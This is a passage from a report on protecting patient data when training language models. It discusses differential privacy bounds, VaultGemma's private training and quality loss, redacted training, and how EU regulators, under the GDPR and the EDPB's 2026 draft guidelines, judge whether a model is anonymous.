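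| 8 | 0.98% |
| 10 | 55% |
| 11 | More than 100% |

For ten units, the bound is e²⁰ × 10⁻⁹ + 10 × e¹⁸ × 10⁻¹⁰, or about 0.55. Summing the δ terms exactly instead of rounding them up lowers it to 0.49, which is still almost no protection.

These are limits on the worst case, and a real model may leak far less. Mitchell and colleagues suggest measuring the actual leakage by planting artificial texts in the training data, each repeated several times. Repeating a real patient's text for such a test would put the patient at greater risk.

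### Protecting a sequence, a letter or a patient

Repetition therefore still matters under differential privacy, but its effect depends on what counts as one unit. If the hospital protects each letter separately with ε at 2, an address block that appears in all 40 of one patient's letters is spread over 40 units, and the formula contains a factor of e⁸⁰, which is too large to be useful. If the unit is the patient's whole file, the factor is e².

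*How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025) gives the example of a bank account number that appears in many of one customer's records. A model trained with differential privacy that protects only single records may still memorise the number.

*Privacy Protection in Self-Evolving Personal Agents* (2026) describes two ways to protect people when fine-tuning a model. The hospital could cap the number of letters per patient and rely on group privacy. With a cap of five, an ε of 0.4 per letter gives an ε of 2 per patient. Or the software could combine all of a patient's letters in each step before limiting the gradient, so that 40 letters could have no more influence than one. The first approach sometimes gives better quality. *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning* (2025) cites experiments in which sampling single examples beat sampling whole users when each user contributed little or computing power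 was scarce.

Even when differential privacy is applied per patient, a model can learn what many patients have in common, such as the asbestos damage among the twelve shipyard workers. Differential privacy limits only how much one worker's letters contribute to what the model learns about the group.

### A model trained privately from the start

Google trained VaultGemma, a model with one billion parameters, with differential privacy from the beginning, on the same mixture of 13 trillion tokens as its Gemma 2 models. The technical report, *VaultGemma* (2025), gives an ε of at most 2 and a δ of at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens.

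The software split long documents and packed short ones together, so a sequence could hold part of one document or several whole ones. The software could also include a document up to seven times, and each repeated sequence counts as a separate unit. If it included a document seven times, and a nine-digit number from that document appeared in one sequence each time, the formula would limit the probability to about 0.13 per cent. More copies elsewhere on the web would raise that limit further.

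In *VaultGemma*, Google's announcement of the model, Sinha and McKenna (2025) say that the model has essentially not learned a fact that occurs in only one training sequence, but can generally provide one that occurs in many. They add that protecting users rather than single sequences would be better where it is clear which data belongs to whom.

Google tested about a million training passages by giving the model 50 tokens and comparing its continuation with the next 50. It found no exact matches and none within a 10 per cent edit distance, while every non-private Gemma model in the comparison had memorised a detectable amount. Finding no matches in a million random passages would suggest a memorisation rate below about three in a million for this test. Other prompts might still extract memorised text, and an average over a million passages is weak evidence about the most repeated ones, but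 the result is much better than the worst case that group privacy allows.

The loss of quality is substantial. These are percentage scores on three of the tests that Google reported:

| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B, not private | GPT-2 1.5B, not private |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy science questions (ARC-E) | 51.78 | 71.34 | 51.10 |
| Choosing a sensible ending (HellaSwag) | 39.09 | 61.04 | 47.91 |
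| Trivia questions (TriviaQA) | 11.24 | 39.75 | 6.00 |

Google compares the result to non-private models from about five years earlier. The drop is largest for trivia, which fits the idea that the model learns facts poorly when they appear only a few times. Gemma 3 is also a newer design, so private training may not explain the whole gap.

Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, checked the claims in encyclopedia articles that models wrote about scientific topics. They found support for 39.5 per cent of VaultGemma's claims and 50.4 per cent of Gemma 3's. GPT-2 scored 39.1 per cent, although its training data ended before the real articles existed. A privately trained model often makes something up instead of leaving out what it failed to learn, which would be dangerous in a discharge letter.

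Private training also takes a lot of compute. Larger batches dilute the noise, so Sinha and McKenna recommend a much smaller model and much larger batches than for ordinary training. VaultGemma trained on 2,048 chips for 100,000 steps of about 518,000 sequences each, or roughly 53 trillion tokens in total.

A hospital with 10,000 letters couldn't do this, but it could privately fine-tune a model that already knows the language. Ramesh and colleagues tried this with GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, and about 20,000 newer Wikipedia articles. These are the shares of supported claims:

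| Training | Science topics | AI topics |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 52.1% | 32.9% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 56.1% | 37.7% |
| Private, ε = 16 | 53.6% | 33.8% |
| Private, ε = 8 | 53.5% | 31.6% |

Private fine-tuning kept about a third of the improvement on science topics and little or none on AI topics, where the facts were newer to the model. It did not noticeably damage what the model already knew. But it protects only the new articles, not GPT-J's original training data.

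### How often a fact must recur

Differential privacy also works a little like a minimum count, but the noise sets the threshold. Ramesh and colleagues trained GPT-2 on invented facts, such as the capitals of fictional places, for 15 passes over the data. Without noise, the model learned facts that appeared once per pass. With ε at 30, a fact had to appear 60 times per pass to be learned. With ε at 13 or less, the model learned none of the facts, even those that appeared 900 times in total.

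The thresholds would probably be lower with more data, because larger batches dilute the noise, so a hospital can't use them to work out how many patients it needs. But a model that strongly protects each patient can learn very little from the only letter about a rare illness. If Feldman is right that models need some single examples to be accurate, differential privacy reduces accuracy in the same way as a minimum count.

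In *N-grams Bayesian Differential Privacy*, Ramadan, Withers and Orr (2021) compared the two approaches directly. They built simple models that predict words from how often three-word sequences occur, using posts by 4.4 million Reddit users as private data and a large collection of news text as public data. Their private method, which takes the user as the unit of privacy, mixes the Reddit counts with the public ones, gives less weight to sequences that few users wrote, and adds noise.

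| Method | Perplexity (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Reddit data without protection | 29.48 |
| k-anonymity with k = 50 | 35.51 |
| Their private method, ε = 0.2 | 35.55 |
| Public data only | 43.00 |
| Standard noise plus public data, ε = 0.2 | 580.46 |
| Standard noise, ε = 0.2 | 894.32 |

On these figures, the hospital could replace a minimum count of 50 with differential privacy with almost no loss of quality. However, the private method also used public text, and the test included only sentences whose three-word sequences were all on a fixed list of about 60,000. Because that list leaves out unusual wording, the test avoids much of the difficulty.

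The guarantee may also be weaker than an ε of 0.2 suggests, because Ramadan and colleagues set the noise according to the largest effect that any user had in the actual Reddit data. Differential privacy normally requires the largest effect possible in any collection, since the amount of noise could itself reveal that an unusual user is present. The comparison is still useful evidence that a count and a private method can reduce a model's usefulness by about the same amount, but only for a very simple kind of model.

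### When k-anonymity leads to differential privacy

Li and colleagues found a way to get differential privacy from k-anonymity itself. Their method has three steps:

1. Include each record with a fixed probability β and leave out the rest.
2. Generalise the chosen records by a rule fixed in advance, such as ten-year age bands.
3. Delete every generalised record that appears fewer than k times, and publish what remains.

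Without the first step, random sampling, the method isn't differentially private for any δ below 1. An attacker who knows everyone else's records could predict that a class will have 29 members without the target and 30 with them, then check the published class. Sampling hides this difference because the size of the published class would vary anyway. It also randomises whether a class meets the threshold, much as the noise does in plausible deniability. When k is 20 and one record in five is sampled, the method satisfies differential privacy with ε = 1 and δ of about 6 × 10⁻⁹.

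The rule in the second step must not depend much on any one record. Ordinary k-anonymisation often breaks this condition, for example by publishing the exact lowest and highest values in a class. Li and colleagues point out that these values can reveal who is in the table. If only one person in town has more than $10 million, a class whose net worth range is $900,000 to $35 million must include that person.

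A language model trained in the ordinary way doesn't meet the condition either. Its parameters determine how it turns a prompt into text, and nothing limits how much one letter in the training data can change them. Drawing batches at random doesn't help, because training normally uses every letter eventually and can fit an unusual one closely.

The hospital's sentence filter comes closer to meeting the theorem's conditions, because splitting letters at full stops doesn't depend on their content. If each patient contributes only one sentence, and the hospital randomly keeps one sentence in five and then deletes any with fewer than 20 copies, the theorem applies. The guarantee also covers any model trained on the result, because differential privacy is preserved under post-processing. But if a patient contributes 40 sentences, group privacy raises an ε of 1 to 40, which is too large to give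 useful protection. Sampling would also discard four-fifths of the hospital's text before the filter removed anything.

Li and colleagues warn that this protection may fail after a second release from the same sample, even a differentially private one. Their method relies on the attacker being unsure what is in the sample, and another release could remove that uncertainty. The hospital would have to draw a new sample for each release and add up the ε values.

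### Protecting only the secrets

Most of a discharge letter isn't secret, so applying noise to all of it may lower the model's quality unnecessarily. *Provably Confidential Language Modelling* (Zhao, Li and Wang, 2022) proposed confidentially redacted training, which concentrates protection on text that might contain a secret. The method first removes repeated sentences and masks any secrets a detector finds. A second, more cautious screen then moves any text with a mask or a possible secret to a private set. The model trains normally on the remaining text and with DP-SGD on the private set.

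The guarantee compares training on text that contains a secret with training on the same text with the secret masked. It hides a patient's number, but not the fact that the letter contained one.

The guarantee depends on the cautious screen. If both the detector and the screen miss a secret, it goes into ordinary training with no protection at all. For secrets drawn from a known distribution, suppose the detector misses a share γ and the cautious screen a share δ₂. The guarantee for the whole method is then

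ε′ = ln(1 + γ(e^ε − 1))

δ′ = γδ + δ₂

With ε = 2 and a detector that misses one secret in ten, ε′ is only about 0.49. But if the cautious screen misses one in a thousand, δ′ is about 0.001. The limit for the nine-digit number is then about 0.1 per cent, more than 100,000 times the limit under full private training. Flagging all text as possibly secret would avoid this, but then every letter would need private training again.

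Zhao and colleagues tested the method on customer-service and booking dialogues. They planted six-digit ID numbers 20 times each and found almost no exposure, even when the detector missed up to half of the secrets. Models with ordinary training and the same imperfect masking memorised the numbers. Removing duplicates probably helped, since it reduced 20 identical sentences to one. Their software detected only exact copies, so a number in 20 differently worded sentences would be harder to protect.

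The method suits ID numbers better than medical histories. A screen might recognise every phone number but miss "transferred from prison after a suicide attempt". Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that even human annotators often disagree about which text is sensitive.

### How large can ε be?

Critics of differential privacy often object that developers choose an ε too large to guarantee much privacy. Ramadan and colleagues call an ε of 5 or more a clear privacy violation, because at 5 one person's data could make some results 148 times as likely. Yet Zhao and colleagues cite earlier work in which models trained with an ε of 8 or 16 resisted extraction in practice.

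Both views can be right, because the same ε protects some secrets much better than others. An ε of 8 still limits the chance of guessing the random nine-digit number in one try to about three in a million. But it allows an attacker who is 10 per cent sure that a record was in the training data to become 99.7 per cent sure.

Che and colleagues work out how hard a secret must be to guess. When δ is zero, the chance of extraction stays below a risk level r, for any r up to one half, if the secret has at least

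1.44 × ε + log₂(number of guesses / r)

bits of uncertainty, measured by its most likely value. For one guess, a one-in-a-million risk and an ε of 2, that is about 22.8 bits. A random nine-digit number has 29.9. A diagnosis that could equally be any of eight illnesses has only three, and their limit would allow an attacker's chance of getting it right to rise from 12.5 to 88 per cent. A hospital that mainly wants to protect diagnoses therefore needs a much smaller ε than one that wants to protect ID numbers, and must accept a greater loss of quality.

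### What others write about a patient

Protecting each patient's file doesn't fully protect a patient who also appears in other people's files. Suppose a woman has a hereditary illness, and letters in her four brothers' files mention it as family history. Her diagnosis is then in five files, so the main factor in the bound is e¹⁰ instead of e².

*How to DP-fy Your Data* describes a way to treat a text as belonging to everyone involved in it, rather than only to, say, the sender of an email. The woman's protection would then cover all five files. But the hospital would have to find every mention of her, including "his sister", and limit the combined influence of those letters. This is difficult for hospital records and nearly impossible for web text, because nobody has a list of the people each page describes.

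## How do data protection regulators decide whether a model is anonymous?

European law sets no minimum k or maximum ε. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers information about people who could be identified by means "reasonably likely to be used". If nobody could identify a patient from the hospital's model by such means, the model is anonymous and the hospital can share it without following the GDPR. Otherwise, the hospital needs a legal basis for storing and sharing the model.

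In September 2026, the Italian data protection authority fined IQVIA Solutions Italy, a health data company, €7 million for unlawfully processing patients' data. Rock Consultancy's *Italian Regulator Fines IQVIA €7 Million* (2026) describes the case as a failed claim of anonymity and warns that removing names doesn't make data anonymous if somebody can still single out a person.

### How the 2014 test treated k-anonymity

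For 12 years, the main European guidance was the Article 29 Working Party's *Opinion 05/2014 on Anonymisation Techniques* (2014). The Working Party, a group of national data protection authorities, judged each technique by whether somebody could still single out a person, link records about the same person, or infer information about someone. It concluded that k-anonymity removes the risk of singling out.

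Cohen and Nissim dispute this, and the disagreement is partly about which records matter. No published row stands out from the others in its class, but their attack isolates a row in the original data. Only their version of the question makes sense for a language model, because the hospital publishes no rows, so the only records to single out are in the training data.

### An insignificant risk for every patient

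The European Data Protection Board (EDPB, 2024), which replaced the Working Party, accepts in its Opinion 28/2024 that AI models usually contain no records that anyone could isolate or link. But it says that personal data may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters, and that people can sometimes extract it. Authorities therefore have to judge each model separately, unless it was designed to provide personal data from its training set. Such a model, for example one that imitates a particular person's voice, can't be anonymous.

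For any other model trained on personal data, two things must both be insignificantly likely, given the means people could reasonably use:

1. Somebody extracts personal data about a person in the training set directly from the model.
2. Somebody obtains such data by querying the model, intentionally or not.

A filter on the hospital's chatbot that blocks phone numbers could reduce the second risk but not the first, because anyone with a copy of the parameters could run the model without the filter.

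Both risks must be insignificant "for any data subject", so a low average isn't enough. The EDPB gives no figure for "insignificant". A one in 10,000 chance of exposure may seem insignificant for one patient, but if each of the hospital's 8,000 patients independently faces that risk, the chance that the model exposes at least one of them is 1 − 0.9999⁸⁰⁰⁰, or about 55 per cent. The wording seems to concern each patient's own risk, but a regulator might be uncomfortable with a model that will probably expose somebody.

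The hospital has to provide evidence that its model is anonymous. The EDPB tells authorities to consider, among other things, how unique the training records are, how much training data there was for each parameter, and whether the developer used methods such as differential privacy. A minimum person count could therefore support the hospital's case, but it wouldn't be enough on its own. Failed attacks wouldn't be enough either, because the EDPB accepts them only as evidence that the model resists those particular attacks. If the hospital can't show that its measures work, an authority may find that it has broken the GDPR's accountability rules, even if nobody has extracted any personal data.

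### Two matching records

The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), adopted as a draft on 7 July 2026, update the 2014 opinion. The EDPB took comments until 30 October and does not appear to have published a final version since, so the details may change. The draft has three criteria, and data that meet all of them count as anonymous:

| Criterion | When the data pass |
|---|---|
| No Record Isolation | No combination of attribute values is unique to one person |
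| No Linkage | Nobody can link a record, with certainty or high likelihood, to one about the same person in another dataset |
| No Inference | Nobody can draw a specific and meaningful conclusion about a person |

No Record Isolation is in effect k-anonymity with k set to 2. Here k is a number of people, because a record includes everything in the data known to relate to one person. A patient's 40 letters form a single record, so repeating the address block in all of them doesn't help meet the criterion.

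But the criterion seems to cover every attribute, not just the quasi-identifiers. In the hospital table at the start of this report, three patients have the same age band and postcode but different diagnoses. The table is 3-anonymous, but each full record is unique, so the table fails the criterion on a literal reading. To pass, each patient would need to match another on diagnosis too, which could create the homogeneity problem and break the third criterion.

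No Record Isolation is the criterion closest to k-anonymity but the least useful for judging a model, because a model has hardly any records to compare. The hospital's letters would almost certainly fail this criterion. LexBlog's *EDPB Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026) points out that detailed clinical profiles are especially likely to be unique.

No Linkage is also mainly about records, but it could apply to an extracted letter. The EDPB expects data to pass if nobody has recorded the information elsewhere and it isn't correlated with other information about the same person, as with answers to an opinion survey without demographic details. Discharge letters are very different, because the family doctor usually has a copy and an insurer may know the date and type of an operation. Even without a name, an extracted letter could match the insurer's file.

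### With and without one patient's data

The third criterion, No Inference, is the most important for a model. An inference is specific if it concerns one identified or identifiable person. To also be meaningful, it must be able to affect that person's rights and interests, rely on the data under test, and go beyond general knowledge or facts about the population.

The EDPB would ideally have the hospital trace how somebody reaches the conclusion. Where that is impossible, as it usually is inside a language model, the hospital can compare two versions of the model. Let D be the hospital's letters, D′ the same letters without any data about Maria Keller, and A the training procedure. The hospital then compares what an attacker with the same side information can conclude about her from

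A(D) and A(D′)

If the conclusion can be drawn only with A(D), it relies on her data. If it can be drawn equally well with A(D′), the EDPB attributes it to what the model learned about people in general.

The draft applies this directly to chatbots. Prompting a model with what one already knows about a person, to get something new about them, can produce a specific inference. If the inference is also meaningful, the model fails the criterion. Here is how that might work for the hospital's model:

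| What the model reveals | Person count | About one identifiable patient? | Would it do so without that patient's data? | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The template sentence | 5,000 | No | Yes | Pass |
| Diabetes, after a prompt that says Keller takes metformin | 600 | Yes | Yes | Pass |
| "The biopsy confirmed cancer", after a prompt with one patient's name and appointment date | 30 | Yes | No | Fail |
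| The rare diagnosis, after a prompt with the patient's name | 1 | Yes | No | Fail |

The cancer sentence would pass a minimum person count of ten, or even 30, but still fail here.

This comparison is much closer to counterfactual memorisation and differential privacy than to counting. It even handles the previous section's example of the woman whose four brothers' letters mention her illness, because D′ leaves out all data relating to a person. The hospital would have to remove her from her brothers' files as well as her own.

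But the comparison is weaker than differential privacy. It tests particular inferences from one set of letters, whereas differential privacy limits one person's effect on every possible result, for every possible set of letters. The EDPB also sets no limit, like ε, on how much the two versions may differ. Training the same model twice can give different results by chance, so comparing a single pair of models could give the wrong answer. The hospital could instead train many models, each on letters from a random half of its patients, as in LiRA.

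Secrets shared by a group remain a difficult case. Removing one of the twelve shipyard workers would hardly change what an attacker could conclude about that worker, so the comparison suggests that the model would pass. But the other eleven workers are hardly the "population at large". In a similar EDPB example, a manager sees only the totals from a staff survey. All the staff took part and nobody gave a score above 3, so the manager knows that every employee is critical of the company. The EDPB treats this information as relating to each employee, which suggests that a regulator might not accept a pass for the shipyard workers.

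### How sure an attacker has to be

Membership inference can also break the third criterion. In the EDPB's example, someone works out that a supposedly anonymous dataset was produced using Alex's data, and therefore that Alex belongs to a rowing club. A model trained on an HIV clinic's letters could reveal much more harmful information in the same way.

The attacker doesn't need to be certain, only confident enough to treat the person differently. This standard is hard to apply to an attack such as LiRA, whose most confident predictions were right about 71 per cent of the time in Hayes and colleagues' experiment. An employer might act on a 71 per cent chance that an applicant had been a patient at a clinic, but the draft doesn't say whether that would be enough.

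An attack that works against only one person in a large dataset can still count as successful, but only if the attacker knows which person it worked on. The EDPB gives the example of an attacker who tries to infer the salary of everyone in a large organisation and gets only one right. Because the attacker can't tell which salary is correct, the attempt doesn't violate the criterion.

Suppose somebody asks the hospital's model for every patient's diagnosis, and it gives one memorised answer among thousands of false ones. If nothing distinguishes the true answer from the others, the model might count as anonymous by the same reasoning. It probably wouldn't if the memorised answer were a phone number, because the attacker could check the number by ringing it. The model might also give the memorised answer an unusually high probability, which would reveal that it was memorised.

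If one patient's data can be extracted from a model, the whole model could count as personal data. The EDPB says that a dataset containing both anonymous and personal data must be treated as personal data unless the parts are handled separately. A hospital can delete one patient's row from a table, but it can't easily separate that patient's influence from the rest of a model's parameters.

### What happens after a failed criterion

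Data that fail a criterion may still be anonymous, but the hospital has to investigate whether somebody could really identify a patient. The 3-anonymous table, for example, might count as anonymous for somebody who knows only a neighbour's age and postcode, but not for a colleague who knows about the neighbour's broken leg.

The answer can differ between organisations, because the draft follows a 2025 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice under which the same data can be personal for one and anonymous for another. In 2014, the Article 29 Working Party had held that if an organisation kept the original records and handed over a version without names, that version remained personal data for everybody. This would have been a serious obstacle for the hospital, which has to keep its letters. The hospital still can't escape the rules by outsourcing, because a company that runs the model on its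 behalf has to judge the data from the hospital's point of view.

The hospital can either assess what each likely attacker could do or, more simply and cautiously, ignore the differences between them. Under the first approach, the result depends heavily on who can use the model. The former husband who has the first page of a patient's letter is a threat if the hospital puts the model online, but perhaps not if only a few doctors can use it. The EDPB warns against assuming that nobody would want to identify a patient, and it doesn't treat a contract that forbids re-identification as equal to a law. It also expects AI agents to make re-identification cheaper.

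A recent Google case shows how much context can matter. EU competition rules require Google to share anonymised search data with rival search engines, including some AI chatbots. In a letter to the European Commission, Talus (2026), the EDPB's chair, accepted that legally imposed contracts could help reduce the risk remaining after technical measures such as removing identifiers. *EDPB's Google search data letter clashes with its own guidance, lawyer says* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the letter described the click data as "highly unique" and suggested adding noise. The lawyer Peter Craddock argues that the letter applies a looser standard than the draft guidelines. Talus stressed that the advice might not suit other cases, so the hospital couldn't safely rely on it.

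In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a new definition of personal data that would have written the organisation-by-organisation approach into the GDPR. Stephenson Harwood's *The EDPB's guidelines on anonymisation* (2026) notes that the EDPB opposed the change. According to Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026), a draft that EU member states were discussing in May 2026 dropped the proposed definition.

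### Does a model contain personal data at all?

These tests assume that a model can contain personal data. Hamburg's data protection authority argued in a 2024 discussion paper that a language model doesn't store personal data, although the GDPR still applies to training and to outputs. A company that only keeps a copy of the hospital's model therefore isn't processing personal data on Hamburg's view, but might be on the EDPB's.

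Stout (2026), in *LLMs Are Not Databases*, makes a similar case for the International Center for Law and Economics, a research organisation. He argues that parameters represent probabilities rather than entries that someone could look up, and that models rarely reproduce training text unless it is repeated or predictable. He adds that a model's statement about a real person may be a guess. He would therefore regulate what models disclose, and he worries that treating models as databases would hold back useful technology.

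Stout's point about guesses is good, and the EDPB's draft largely accommodates it, because an inference that doesn't rely on a person's data isn't meaningful. His point about rarity is less convincing. He derives a rate of about 0.1 per cent from the GPT-2 study by Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, dividing the confirmed cases of memorisation by all the samples generated. But the researchers checked only a small fraction of those samples, so the true rate could be much higher. He also lists phone numbers among the predictable strings that models tend to memorise. Their format is predictable, but the digits usually aren't, so a model that gives a stranger's number correctly has probably learned it from somewhere.

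Even a very low rate wouldn't satisfy a test that applies to every patient. Stout mainly discusses US law, where liability generally depends on disclosure, use or access, whereas the GDPR also covers storage.

In reply to the database argument, the EDPB says that information can relate to a person even when its encoding hides the connection. A compressed file contains no readable sentences, but it still holds a letter if software can restore it. The comparison is imperfect because decompression restores every letter exactly, while a model may reproduce one patient's letter, garble another's and retain almost nothing of a third.

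Under the EDPB's test, a model's anonymity depends on whether somebody could obtain the data by reasonable means, and the answer can change after the hospital releases the model. If the model had memorised a patient's letter but was very unlikely to generate it, as with much of *The Da Vinci Code* in Cooper and colleagues' test, the model might count as anonymous today. The same parameters could become personal data if someone later developed a better extraction method, and the hospital could not recall copies it had already published.
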